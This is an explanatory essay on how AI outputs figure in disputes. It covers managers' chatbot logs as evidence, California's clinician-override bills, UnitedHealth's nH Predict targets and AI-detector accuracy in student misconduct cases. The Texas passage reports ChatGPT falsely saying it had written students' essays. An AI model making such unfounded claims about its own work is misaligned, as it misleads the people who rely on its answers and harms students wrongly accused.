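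"An AI fired the worker" could easily obscure human responsibility, since it leaves out everyone at Andon Labs. The company was fairly open about its part. It admitted in its announcement that "we had to remind her to act", and it says it would step in to stop an illegal or unethical decision. It also employs the staff on guaranteed pay with full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Another employer could copy the arrangement but conceal the prompting and tell the employee that the AI made the decision.

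### Whether other people accept the excuse

Some experiments suggest that an employer might avoid some blame by delegating a decision to a machine. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, 2023). The researchers attributed this to people being less likely to think that an algorithm is motivated by prejudice. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people could escape blame for a bad outcome more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

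In both experiments, the machine took over the task, so observers had less reason to look for a human motive. A manager who asks a chatbot for advice but makes the final decision still has motives, and observers who know this may be less forgiving. An experiment could test the excuse directly by describing the same unfair dismissal to all participants and varying whether the manager acted alone, on a colleague's advice or on a chatbot's. It should also vary whether participants can read the manager's prompts, because these may reveal a motive that the AI's involvement would otherwise hide.

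### Chat logs as evidence against the superior

In the Krafton case, the superior, Kim, admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. ChatGPT's answer survived because Kim had complained about it in a message to Park, and the takeover strategy survived because Kim had shared it with a colleague. In the translated message, Kim wrote that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. That may mean its earlier answers were more encouraging, but nobody can tell without the log.

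In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Mayer Brown lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger write that the court relied on the chatbot exchanges to establish pretext. This may overstate the role of the exchanges. Will's analysis of the dismissals depends mainly on Krafton's change of reasons and on how much it already knew about the founders' roles. Krafton might well have lost without the exchanges, although they made its motive much harder to deny. The lawyers also note that the ruling sets no new legal standard for the use of AI.

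Asking a chatbot about a legal problem may be less private than asking a lawyer. Confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice are usually privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit can't demand to see them. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's own use of AI may not be privileged if it doesn't involve legal advice from counsel. Dhanawade and colleagues advise companies to treat such chats like any other unprivileged communication and to have a policy on how long to keep them. They add that deleting chats may make matters worse.

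A chat log is useful evidence because it can show whether a manager honestly relied on the chatbot or used it as a pretext. Asking "Does this attendance record meet our policy's threshold for dismissal?" suggests that the manager had yet to decide, while asking "How do I dismiss this person without paying the bonus?" suggests that the decision came first. The log also shows which facts the manager left out, how many times they asked, and whether they asked before or after the decision.

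A chat log can clear a manager who asked a neutral question, included the facts in the employee's favour and acted on the answer. In the Autofit case, a saved conversation would have shown whether Guevara or ChatGPT had introduced the subject of pay. Managers who use AI honestly therefore have a reason to keep their logs, although a careful manager could stage a neutral conversation after deciding.

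Employees can use this evidence only if they can obtain it. The Krafton trial record contained 1,538 joint exhibits, and with up to $250 million at stake, it was worth paying lawyers to find Kim's messages. An accountant who hears "ChatGPT says to" has no comparable way to find out what the chief executive typed.

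## The clinician's right to override

An override is a decision by an authorised person to depart from an AI output. A hospital can permit nurses to override a risk score and still punish them for doing so. Permission means that the nurse's decision determines the patient's care. Protection concerns what happens to the nurse afterwards, such as whether a manager may cut the nurse's shifts or the hospital may blame the nurse in court.

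On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, which secures the permission, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have added the protection. Both bills concern clinical decision support systems, software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions had pushed for nine AI bills and got seven. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the result but said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare.

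### What the two bills contained

California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when a system's output informs care. They also may not let AI independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

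According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the July version of the bill leaves enforcement to the regulators that already oversee hospitals and professionals. The Board expected its routine costs to be minor, which is plausible because the bill creates so little new procedure. A nurse whose hospital orders staff to obey every alert can report the hospital to its regulator, but the analysis describes no way for the nurse to recover lost shifts.

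California's AB 2575 would have created a right to override by barring employers from retaliating against workers in direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," a system's output. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text, which the legislature passed on 31 August. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces its employment laws and could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and issued citations. The bill left workers' other duties in place, including the duty to meet the standard of care (what a reasonably careful professional would do in the same circumstances). Workers would also still have had to follow their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to defer to the software.

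| Situation | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital orders nurses never to depart from an alert | Probably breaches the duty to preserve their judgement | Nurses who ignored the order would have kept the bill's protection |
| A hospital cuts a nurse's shifts because of an override | Gives the nurse no complaint procedure of their own | The nurse could have gone to the Labor Commissioner |
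| A hospital disciplines a nurse for not examining the patient | Allows it | Would have allowed it |
| A patient sues a software developer over a wrong output that a nurse followed | Does not address it | The developer could not have argued that the nurse's failure to override ended its liability |

The last row concerns what lawyers call a superseding cause, a later event significant enough to end the responsibility of whoever made the first mistake. Suppose a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, a nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the nurse should have caught the error, so the nurse alone is responsible for the death. According to a California Assembly analysis, California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure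 to override ended their own liability. They could still have asked a jury to assign the clinician a share of the fault, or shown that they took reasonable precautions.

This clause would have helped patients more than nurses. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so a hospital gains little in court by blaming its own nurse. A developer gains much more by blaming the nurse, because it doesn't employ them. The clause also left patients free to sue an individual clinician for malpractice.

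Another obstacle is that clinicians often know too little about a system to judge when to override it. Earlier versions of AB 2575 addressed this. The June text would have let staff ask for an inventory of the systems in use and a summary of each one's limitations, validation and performance (LegiScan, *AB 2575*, 2026), but lawmakers dropped these provisions before the final vote. SB 503, a separate law that Newsom signed, will require developers to give hospitals similar information, mainly so that hospitals can look for bias. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this, because developers generally don't want to provide the information. But a nurse on the ward may never see what developers send to the hospital.

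### Nurses, doctors and hospitals

Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that nurses' bosses expected them to follow AI outputs. When the AI was wrong, she said, nurses were in a "double bind", because they could follow it and take the blame or override it and risk retaliation. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association, which sponsored both bills, added that nurses have a professional duty to speak up for patients, and that they can't double-check some AI tools because they don't know what goes into them. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, California Nurses Association president Sandy Reding accused healthcare corporations of wanting machines to overrule nurses and nurses to keep quiet about it.

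These claims come from a union campaigning for a bill, and the union gives no count of nurses whom employers have punished for overriding AI. But a low count would not prove much, since nurses who expect punishment may never override it.

Some complaints at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente concern software that neither bill would have covered. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls there, told Johnson that, because her voice is hoarse, she struggles with technology that scores her empathy. The score rates the worker and does not help anyone choose a treatment, so it falls outside AB 2575's definition of clinical decision support. Pillion has no clinical recommendation to override, so she would need a way to challenge the score itself. In July, Kaiser and other organisations opposed AB 1979 unless lawmakers amended it.

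Doctors had mixed views. An emergency physician at Kaiser told Capitol Weekly that an AI tool for writing notes was helpful, despite needing frequent corrections, but that its suggested diagnoses and treatments were much less helpful. The tool sometimes gave minor symptoms almost as much weight as major ones, and the physician often wanted to delete much of what it suggested. Sarah Rahman, the chief medical information officer at Highland Hospital in Oakland, agreed with the aim of AB 2575 but worried that it put low-risk and high-risk tools under the same rules. The California Medical Association opposed the bill. So a doctor may value the freedom to ignore software and still not want a labour agency to settle disputes about it. Doctors also supervise nurses, and a nurse's override can conflict with a doctor's plan.

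Hospitals argued that the bill would protect bad decisions. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition that included physicians' organisations and health plans told senators that, under the bill, workers could override a system without review or supervision. The coalition said hospitals would risk liability for correcting a clinician's error through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine their decisions. It also objected to the cost of disclosure duties that lawmakers later removed.

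The final text doesn't support the claim about discipline. It let the Labor Commissioner consider whether the employer had another reason for acting, such as a failure to meet the standard of care. Even the June version preserved that standard. After the veto, the hospital association wrote in its bill tracker entry on AB 2575 that the bill would have barred adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". The bill would have done so in some cases, but harm alone doesn't show that a decision was bad. For example, a nurse might question an alert that recommends rapid intravenous fluids for a patient with severe heart failure, because the fluid could flood the patient's lungs. If the patient gets worse, the nurse may still have made the best choice with the information available.

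The coalition had a better point about the risk of a complaint. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for careless work could have faced an investigation whenever the nurse had also overridden an alert. Even if the hospital won, it would have spent time and money defending itself, and some managers might have let careless work pass to avoid that.

### Newsom's reason for the veto

According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise. His veto message did not mention the liability clause, so the public doesn't know whether he objected to it.

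The final text of AB 2575 had already addressed this objection. It expressly did not require the Commissioner to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, and it left malpractice to the courts and licences to the licensing boards. Whether this answers Newsom depends on the case. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse who overrode a sepsis alert, and says it did so because the nurse failed to record the patient's blood pressure. The Commissioner could check whether the hospital had suspended other nurses for the same lapse, and what the manager wrote at the time. This is ordinary evidence of pretext, the kind that decided the Krafton and Autofit cases, and the Commissioner would need no medical training to weigh it.

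But suppose the hospital says that the nurse misread the patient's condition, and no other nurse has made a similar mistake. The Commissioner would struggle to decide whether that reason was genuine without judging how serious the misreading was. Newsom's objection applies to cases like this, but it seems a better argument for having a panel of clinicians advise the Commissioner than for having no protection. The panel would add to the cost. In July, before lawmakers removed the disclosure duties, the Commissioner's office estimated its costs at $3 million to $7 million a year.

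The word "solely" would also have limited the bill's protection for nurses. A hospital with any other genuine reason for punishing a nurse could have argued that the override was not the only one, and most people who have worked on a busy ward for a year have a late chart or a missed signature on record. The bill would therefore have protected nurses well only against managers who openly punished overrides.

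Even after the veto, nurses who report a faulty alert have some protection, because California's Health and Safety Code already bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. The law leaves a gap for nurses who quietly depart from the output and carry on working. Bihorac similarly observes that a law can leave judgement with the clinician without settling what happens when exercising that judgement means resisting a system the institution bought and encouraged everyone to use.

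AB 1979 also depends on clinicians using the judgement it preserves. Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% with support from a systematically biased model. Those clinicians were presumably free to reject its advice. Like the diagnostic experiments described earlier, the study suggests that permission to override won't help much if clinicians don't notice the error.

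### Length-of-stay targets at UnitedHealth

An employer can also make permission to override worthless by setting a target that leaves no room for overrides, without forbidding or punishing any particular one. Critics accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of doing this with nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction.

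If the target applied to each patient, an employee could not have approved even one extra day for a predicted stay of 20 days without missing it, because 1% of 20 days is less than five hours. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee would have 20 extra days to divide among 100 such patients. Giving 20 patients one day each would use them all, and the employee would then have to hold the other 80 to the prediction. Under either reading, the employee was formally allowed to depart from the software, but would soon miss the target by doing so for every patient who seemed to need it.

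Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used nH Predict to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that employees who departed from its predictions faced discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage is based on the government's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

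The families allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and they treat this as the software's error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. Patients who appeal probably have unusually strong cases, so the reversals are weak evidence about the other 998 denials. They do suggest that UnitedHealth's staff were letting through some denials that would be reversed on review. If the staff could have corrected those decisions themselves, a strict target would help explain why they didn't.

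### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Ortega's double bind also exists in court. A clinician who follows a wrong output may be liable for failing to think independently, and one who rejects a correct output may be liable for ignoring a warning. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary people assign this blame in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. American adults, acting as jurors, read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether it had found the problem. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

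| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

In each version of a case, the radiologist made the same mistake about the same scan, and only the software's answer differed. When the radiologist had rejected a correct AI warning, the share of participants siding with the patient was 23 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 15 points higher for the cancer than when the AI had also missed the problem. But agreeing with a mistaken AI was a weak defence. Half or more of the participants still sided against the radiologist, which was not significantly different from the result with no AI.

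These participants read a short summary and did not hear expert witnesses or argue with eleven other jurors, either of which could change the result. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, and a competent defence lawyer would make sure a real jury heard the error rate.

Given these results, fear of liability should push radiologists towards accepting the AI's flags, but not its negative findings. A radiologist who dismisses a flag risks the 73% or 79% outcome if the flag turns out to be right. Following a false flag mostly leads to a further scan or a biopsy, which takes the patient's time and money and causes worry, but rarely leads to a lawsuit. When the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who agrees gets little legal protection from that finding, and one who is still suspicious has good reason to order an extra test.

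Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans and 50 of the flags are correct. A careful radiologist could safely dismiss 800 of the false ones after a second look. If fear of being sued stops the radiologist from dismissing any, 800 patients have follow-up tests they didn't need. As in the earlier model of overrides, the incentives are unequal, because the patient bears most of the harm from following a wrong flag.

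AB 2575 would have stopped an employer from punishing the radiologist solely for dismissing a flag, but the patient could still have sued, and the flag would still have been evidence.

### Protecting mistaken overrides

When an AI is accurate, most overrides may be mistakes. If a hospital's nurses were wrong as often as the clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendations in the ear disease study, about 68 of every 100 protected overrides would be mistakes. The hospitals' worry is therefore serious, and it will become more so as the systems improve.

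However, punishing the 68 overrides would also discourage the other 32, because a nurse doesn't know in advance which kind she is making. Whether a hospital should want fewer overrides depends on how much harm is done by wrongly overriding the system and by wrongly following it. If a sepsis system recommends antibiotics, wrongly overriding it delays treatment for a deadly infection, while wrongly following it gives someone antibiotics they didn't need. The first mistake is usually much worse, so the hospital should want nurses to override only when they have strong grounds. If a system instead recommends sending patients home early, wrongly following it may be more dangerous, and the hospital should want nurses to object even when they are unsure. A rule that treats all overrides alike will be too strict for one of these systems or too lax for the other.

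A hospital can deal with careless overrides by asking whether it would have disciplined the nurse for the same decision if there had been no AI. It would have if the nurse sent a feverish, confused patient home without an examination, and having overridden an alert is no excuse. If the nurse examined the patient, found a harmless explanation and wrote it down, the hospital probably wouldn't have disciplined the nurse, even if the explanation later proved wrong. AB 2575 came close to this test because it barred punishment based solely on the override and left every other ground available.

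The test needs one adjustment, since an alert is also information. A nurse who ignores an abnormal blood result is careless even if the patient looks well, and an alert from a system with a good record deserves similar attention. So a hospital can reasonably require nurses to check any patient the system flags, and discipline those who don't, but it can't reasonably require them to reach the system's conclusion. This would meet much of the coalition's objection to overrides "without review or supervision", as a senior colleague could still review the nurse's decision and change it.

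The same reasoning applies to reliance, which AB 2575 also covered. The bill preserved the duty to exercise independent judgement, so following an AI was not always an excuse. It would have protected a nurse who checked the patient before following a plausible recommendation, but a nurse who accepted a dose ten times too high without reading it could still have faced discipline.

### When nurses used a score to question doctors

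In most of these disputes, an employer or insurer uses an AI output to control someone lower in the hierarchy. Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina instead used the output of a system called Sepsis Watch to raise concerns with doctors who outranked them. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins describe this in their study *Repairing Innovation* (2020).

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognise early and needs prompt treatment. Sepsis Watch used a deep-learning model to estimate each emergency department patient's risk. Doctors already had too many alerts, so nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores on a tablet and reviewed the records of high-risk patients. The nurses then phoned the doctor in charge to discuss whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis, and the doctor made the diagnosis.

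Nurses do not usually phone an emergency doctor to suggest a diagnosis for a patient they have not seen. The score gave them a reason to call that did not depend on their rank or on claiming to know better than the doctor. More importantly, the hospital had made the calls part of their job. If a nurse had privately asked a chatbot about a patient and phoned the doctor with the answer, she would have had neither a tested system nor the hospital's backing, and the doctor would probably have been much less receptive.

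The nurses also made the score more useful than it would have been alone. The model could not show why it had flagged a patient, so they searched the records for details that a doctor would find relevant. In terms of Walton's questions, they were supplying the backup evidence. A doctor who heard about a patient's falling blood pressure and rising heart rate could assess the claim without trusting the software. Sometimes the records also showed the nurse that the doctor was already treating the patient for sepsis or had good reason not to.

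Calling doctors about the system's sepsis alerts took a lot of work that its designers had not fully anticipated. Some doctors found the calls irritating, especially when they were busy or had already considered sepsis. The nurses learned to choose when to call, watch their tone, and present the risk without seeming to tell the doctor what to do. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the nurses were mending working relationships that the new system had disrupted. The work was skilled and often tiring, and the hospital could easily overlook it, since a performance report on the software would show the alerts and treatments but not how the nurses had handled the doctors.

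The nurses' position was also uncomfortable, and it resembled an accountability-authority asymmetry. They had to make the call and absorb the doctor's annoyance, although they had not produced the score and could not order the treatment. But they could read the chart, speak to the person who would decide, and give reasons, none of which the bank workers in the section on algorithmic management could do to much effect.

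Elish and Watkins studied one wealthy teaching hospital whose clinicians had helped develop the system, and they did not set out to measure whether it saved lives. Their account is good evidence that a score can help a junior person be heard. It doesn't show that doctors would listen at a hospital that installed the same software but skipped the nurses' chart reviews. Doctors also did not have to obey the score. A doctor who disagreed could say so on the phone, and the nurse could answer with something from the patient's record.

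## AI evidence in disputes between students and teachers

A teacher who shows a student the output of an AI detector often has no other evidence to support it, whereas the nurses at Duke could back up a risk score with facts from the patient's record. Neither the teacher nor the student can see why the essay got its score, yet the university may rely on that score to fail the student or withhold a degree.

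### How a detector reaches a score

Some detectors measure how predictable an essay is, using a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it. An essay with few surprising words has low perplexity, which counts as a sign of AI because chatbots tend to choose likely words. Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers train a neural network on many human and AI texts until it can tell them apart, without specifying which features it should use. Both methods produce a number, and the essay counts as AI-written if the number crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold prevents some false accusations but lets more AI-written essays through.

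Even specialists disagree about how GPTZero, a leading AI detector, works. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text, whereas *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier.

A plagiarism checker finds the source the student copied, so the student and an appeal panel can compare the two texts. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, recalls a decade of building such tools and says their evidence held up in hearings because nobody could argue with a matched sentence and a publication date. An AI-written essay has no such source. As Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, a detector can't provide evidence that a text is AI-generated,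 so nobody can cross-check its output. A student can therefore judge a detector's score only by how accurate the detector has been on other people's texts.

### How many flagged students are innocent

Universities often use Turnitin's AI detector. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says that the tool flags text only at 98% confidence, and that the university wants to know more about how Turnitin calculates this figure. As with the 99% accurate detector described earlier, the chance that a flagged essay was written without AI also depends on how many students used AI, so it is not necessarily 2%.

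Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and a detector catches 90 of those. The detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written essays it wrongly flags. If that rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 innocent students, so 9% of the flagged students are innocent. If the rate is 5%, it flags 45 innocent students, a third of everyone flagged. The table shows how the innocent share changes with the number of AI-written essays, if the detector always catches 90% of them.

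| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Innocent share of those flagged, at a 5% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | 33% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 73% | 35% | 1% |

When fewer students use AI, an AI detector will tend to flag fewer students correctly and more by mistake. A flag is therefore weakest as evidence in a class where almost everyone writes their own work.

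AI use is probably now common in many classes. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* warns that much of this use may have been permitted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI help. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as AI-written. Where AI use is this common, most of the work that even a mediocre detector flags will have involved AI.

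If its errors were independent, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a 33% chance of flagging at least one of a student's 40 honest essays. Real errors probably cluster on certain writing styles, so a few students face repeated accusations and most face none. A student with autism raised this problem in a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the student said that the software had also flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work.

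### Detector accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best detectors now flag very little human writing as AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of the same passages. The commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. An older open-source detector did little better than guessing. When Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (the 0.02% in the table). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*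 (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages.

Epoch AI's passages came from well-known writers, and even a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human writing would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495 passages. Isley and colleagues used texts closer to student work: essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT was available. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the rates per essay were lower.

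None of the five studies tested Turnitin, which features in most of the disputes below, so a university can't defend a Turnitin score by citing their results or the record of Pangram, a competitor. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Turnitin had declined to make its detector available for testing. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* quotes Turnitin's own false positive rate of 0.51% on academic writing. If that figure is right, about 5% of the students flagged in the example with 100 AI-written essays would be innocent.

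Detectors miss AI text much more often than they wrongly flag human text. In the study of abstracts, Pangram missed between 27% and 45% of the AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author's style, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. A student can also run an essay through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to escape detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked against one humanizer. But when Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-rewritten abstracts through another in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of them. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a student wrote the essay.

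### Non-native writers and polished English

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that AI detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) summarises the experiment, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from an English test for non-native speakers but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely cause was that detectors treat low perplexity, or predictable wording, as a sign of AI, and writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

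Whether this bias persists depends on the detector. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that their commercial detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. A teacher's result could therefore depend heavily on which free tool they use. Chambers and Kelley found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of other posts.

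Even a detector without this bias can flag non-native writers more often if they use AI to correct their English. Karr and colleagues had an AI improve the prose of abstracts written between 2013 and 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The AI had instructions to rewrite the prose, so its edits probably went beyond correcting grammar. Still, a student who wrote every argument and then asked a chatbot to fix the English could get the same label as one who had the chatbot write the whole essay.

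### What a hearing would still decide

A perfectly accurate detector would settle whether AI produced an essay's wording, but a misconduct charge also requires that the student broke a rule. That depends on what the course allowed, what the student disclosed and how much of the work the AI did.

Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a case that reached the Council of State, the highest court for education disputes in the Netherlands. A marketing student at the University of Groningen had submitted a thesis with AI-generated errors in its reference list. The student immediately admitted using ChatGPT to reorganise the list and supplied an earlier version without the errors. The university still found fraud, because the main text cited three sources that were missing from the list and it believed AI had invented them. The judge searched online,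 found a matching academic source for each, and cleared the student of fraud. An AI detector could not have helped, since everyone agreed that the student had used AI.

A detector's accuracy affects how much a student's evidence should count, so a teacher might reasonably ask why a student should get a hearing over authorship when the detector wrongly flags only one human text in 5,000. Suppose 80% of innocent students can produce convincing drafts, and 5% of guilty students can fake them. In the example with 100 AI-written essays and a 5% false positive rate, 36 innocent students and about 5 guilty ones would be flagged and have convincing drafts, so a panel should believe a student who produces them. If the false positive rate were one in 5,000 (0.02%), there would be about 0.14 innocent students for every 4.5 guilty ones, and a student with the same drafts would have only about a 3% chance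 of being innocent.

A university with an excellent detector could reasonably demand stronger evidence of authorship, such as a supervised piece of writing. It would have to be sure that the 0.02% figure applied to the kind of text in question, and the figure may not apply if the student had permission to polish the English with AI. The hearing would then deal mostly with permission and penalty. It could also be short, and an exchange of emails may be enough if the student admits using AI and accepts a minor penalty.

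### Accusations in Texas, Australia and New York

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes for many of them, and the instructor temporarily withheld grades from students who were about to graduate. The university later cleared several students and said that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the accusations. ChatGPT lacked the expertise to be an authority on this question, because it had no record of what it had written for other users and no tested ability to recognise its own work. The instructor had checked the essays twice, but asking the same question again adds very little evidence.

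Y94 (2025) reports that Australian Catholic University, which used AI-detection software, registered nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called those figures "substantially overstated" but said it had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation. One nursing student waited six months while her transcript read "results withheld", which could have lost her a graduate job.

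Turnitin had warned that its detector should not be the only basis for action against a student. RNZ (2025) reports that a paramedic student who asked for more evidence received a copy of the original assignment, which was identical to the AI report but without the highlighting. According to Futurism, the university's integrity officers asked students for their notes and entire internet search histories. This left students to prove that they had not used AI. The university dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after internal documents first showed problems with it. The dismissals don't show how often the detector was wrong, because the university may have dismissed cases against some guilty students for lack of evidence and punished some innocent ones.

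Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, took his case to court. Marber (2026), the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, writes that a professor gave Newby's history essay a zero after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and said a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

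The professor had recommended only a three-hour course on academic integrity. He later told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. But the office wrote in its notice that the professor had found Newby responsible. The official who sent the notice also rejected Newby's appeal, saying a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

In January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the university had denied Newby an adviser and ignored his evidence, and that an appeal to the person who made the decision was not a real appeal. She did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector was reliable, so her ruling would apply equally to a university with a much better detector and the same procedure.

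### The burden and standard of proof

The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university and says students don't have to disprove the accusation. The university must share its evidence, including any detector report, and weigh the report against other information. The standard of proof is the balance of probability, meaning the decision-maker must find that misconduct is more likely than not.

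On its own, this standard offers innocent students little protection from a detector. In the example with 100 AI-written essays and a 5% false positive rate, a flagged essay is 67% likely to be AI-written. A panel could find every flagged student guilty on the balance of probability, knowing that a third of them were innocent. If the panel had to be 95% sure, a flag would not be enough even with a 1% false positive rate, because a flagged essay would be only 91% likely to be AI-written. The requirement to consider other evidence protects the innocent third, since drafts, notes and an interview can help a panel tell them from the guilty.

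Universities often neglected relevant evidence in the cases that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) published in July 2025. In one case from *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student told examiners that they had used Google to find synonyms, and the misconduct panel treated this as an admission of using AI. The university had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers, or asked for drafts, although its procedures said it would. The OIA told it to reconsider the allegations, but accepted its finding that another person had given the student too much help. In another case, the university shared none of its evidence with a student with autism before an oral examination, then relied on the examination alone. That student also won, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

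The OIA chose these cases to illustrate good and bad practice, so they don't show how often universities make mistakes. Few students complain to it about AI, and its annual report for 2025 says AI has not been an area of rapid growth in its casework. That could mean most universities handle the accusations well, or that students with light penalties don't think a complaint is worth the trouble.

The Dutch standard appears to be stricter. The Council of State requires solid evidence of AI fraud, and in a case at the Open Universiteit a student cited the Council's earlier decisions to argue that fraud must be proven beyond reasonable doubt. Universities can still win under this standard, as the Council ruled against two other students in the summer of 2026. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court also upheld a master's student's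 dismissal over an AI-written thesis, pointing to its fabricated references.

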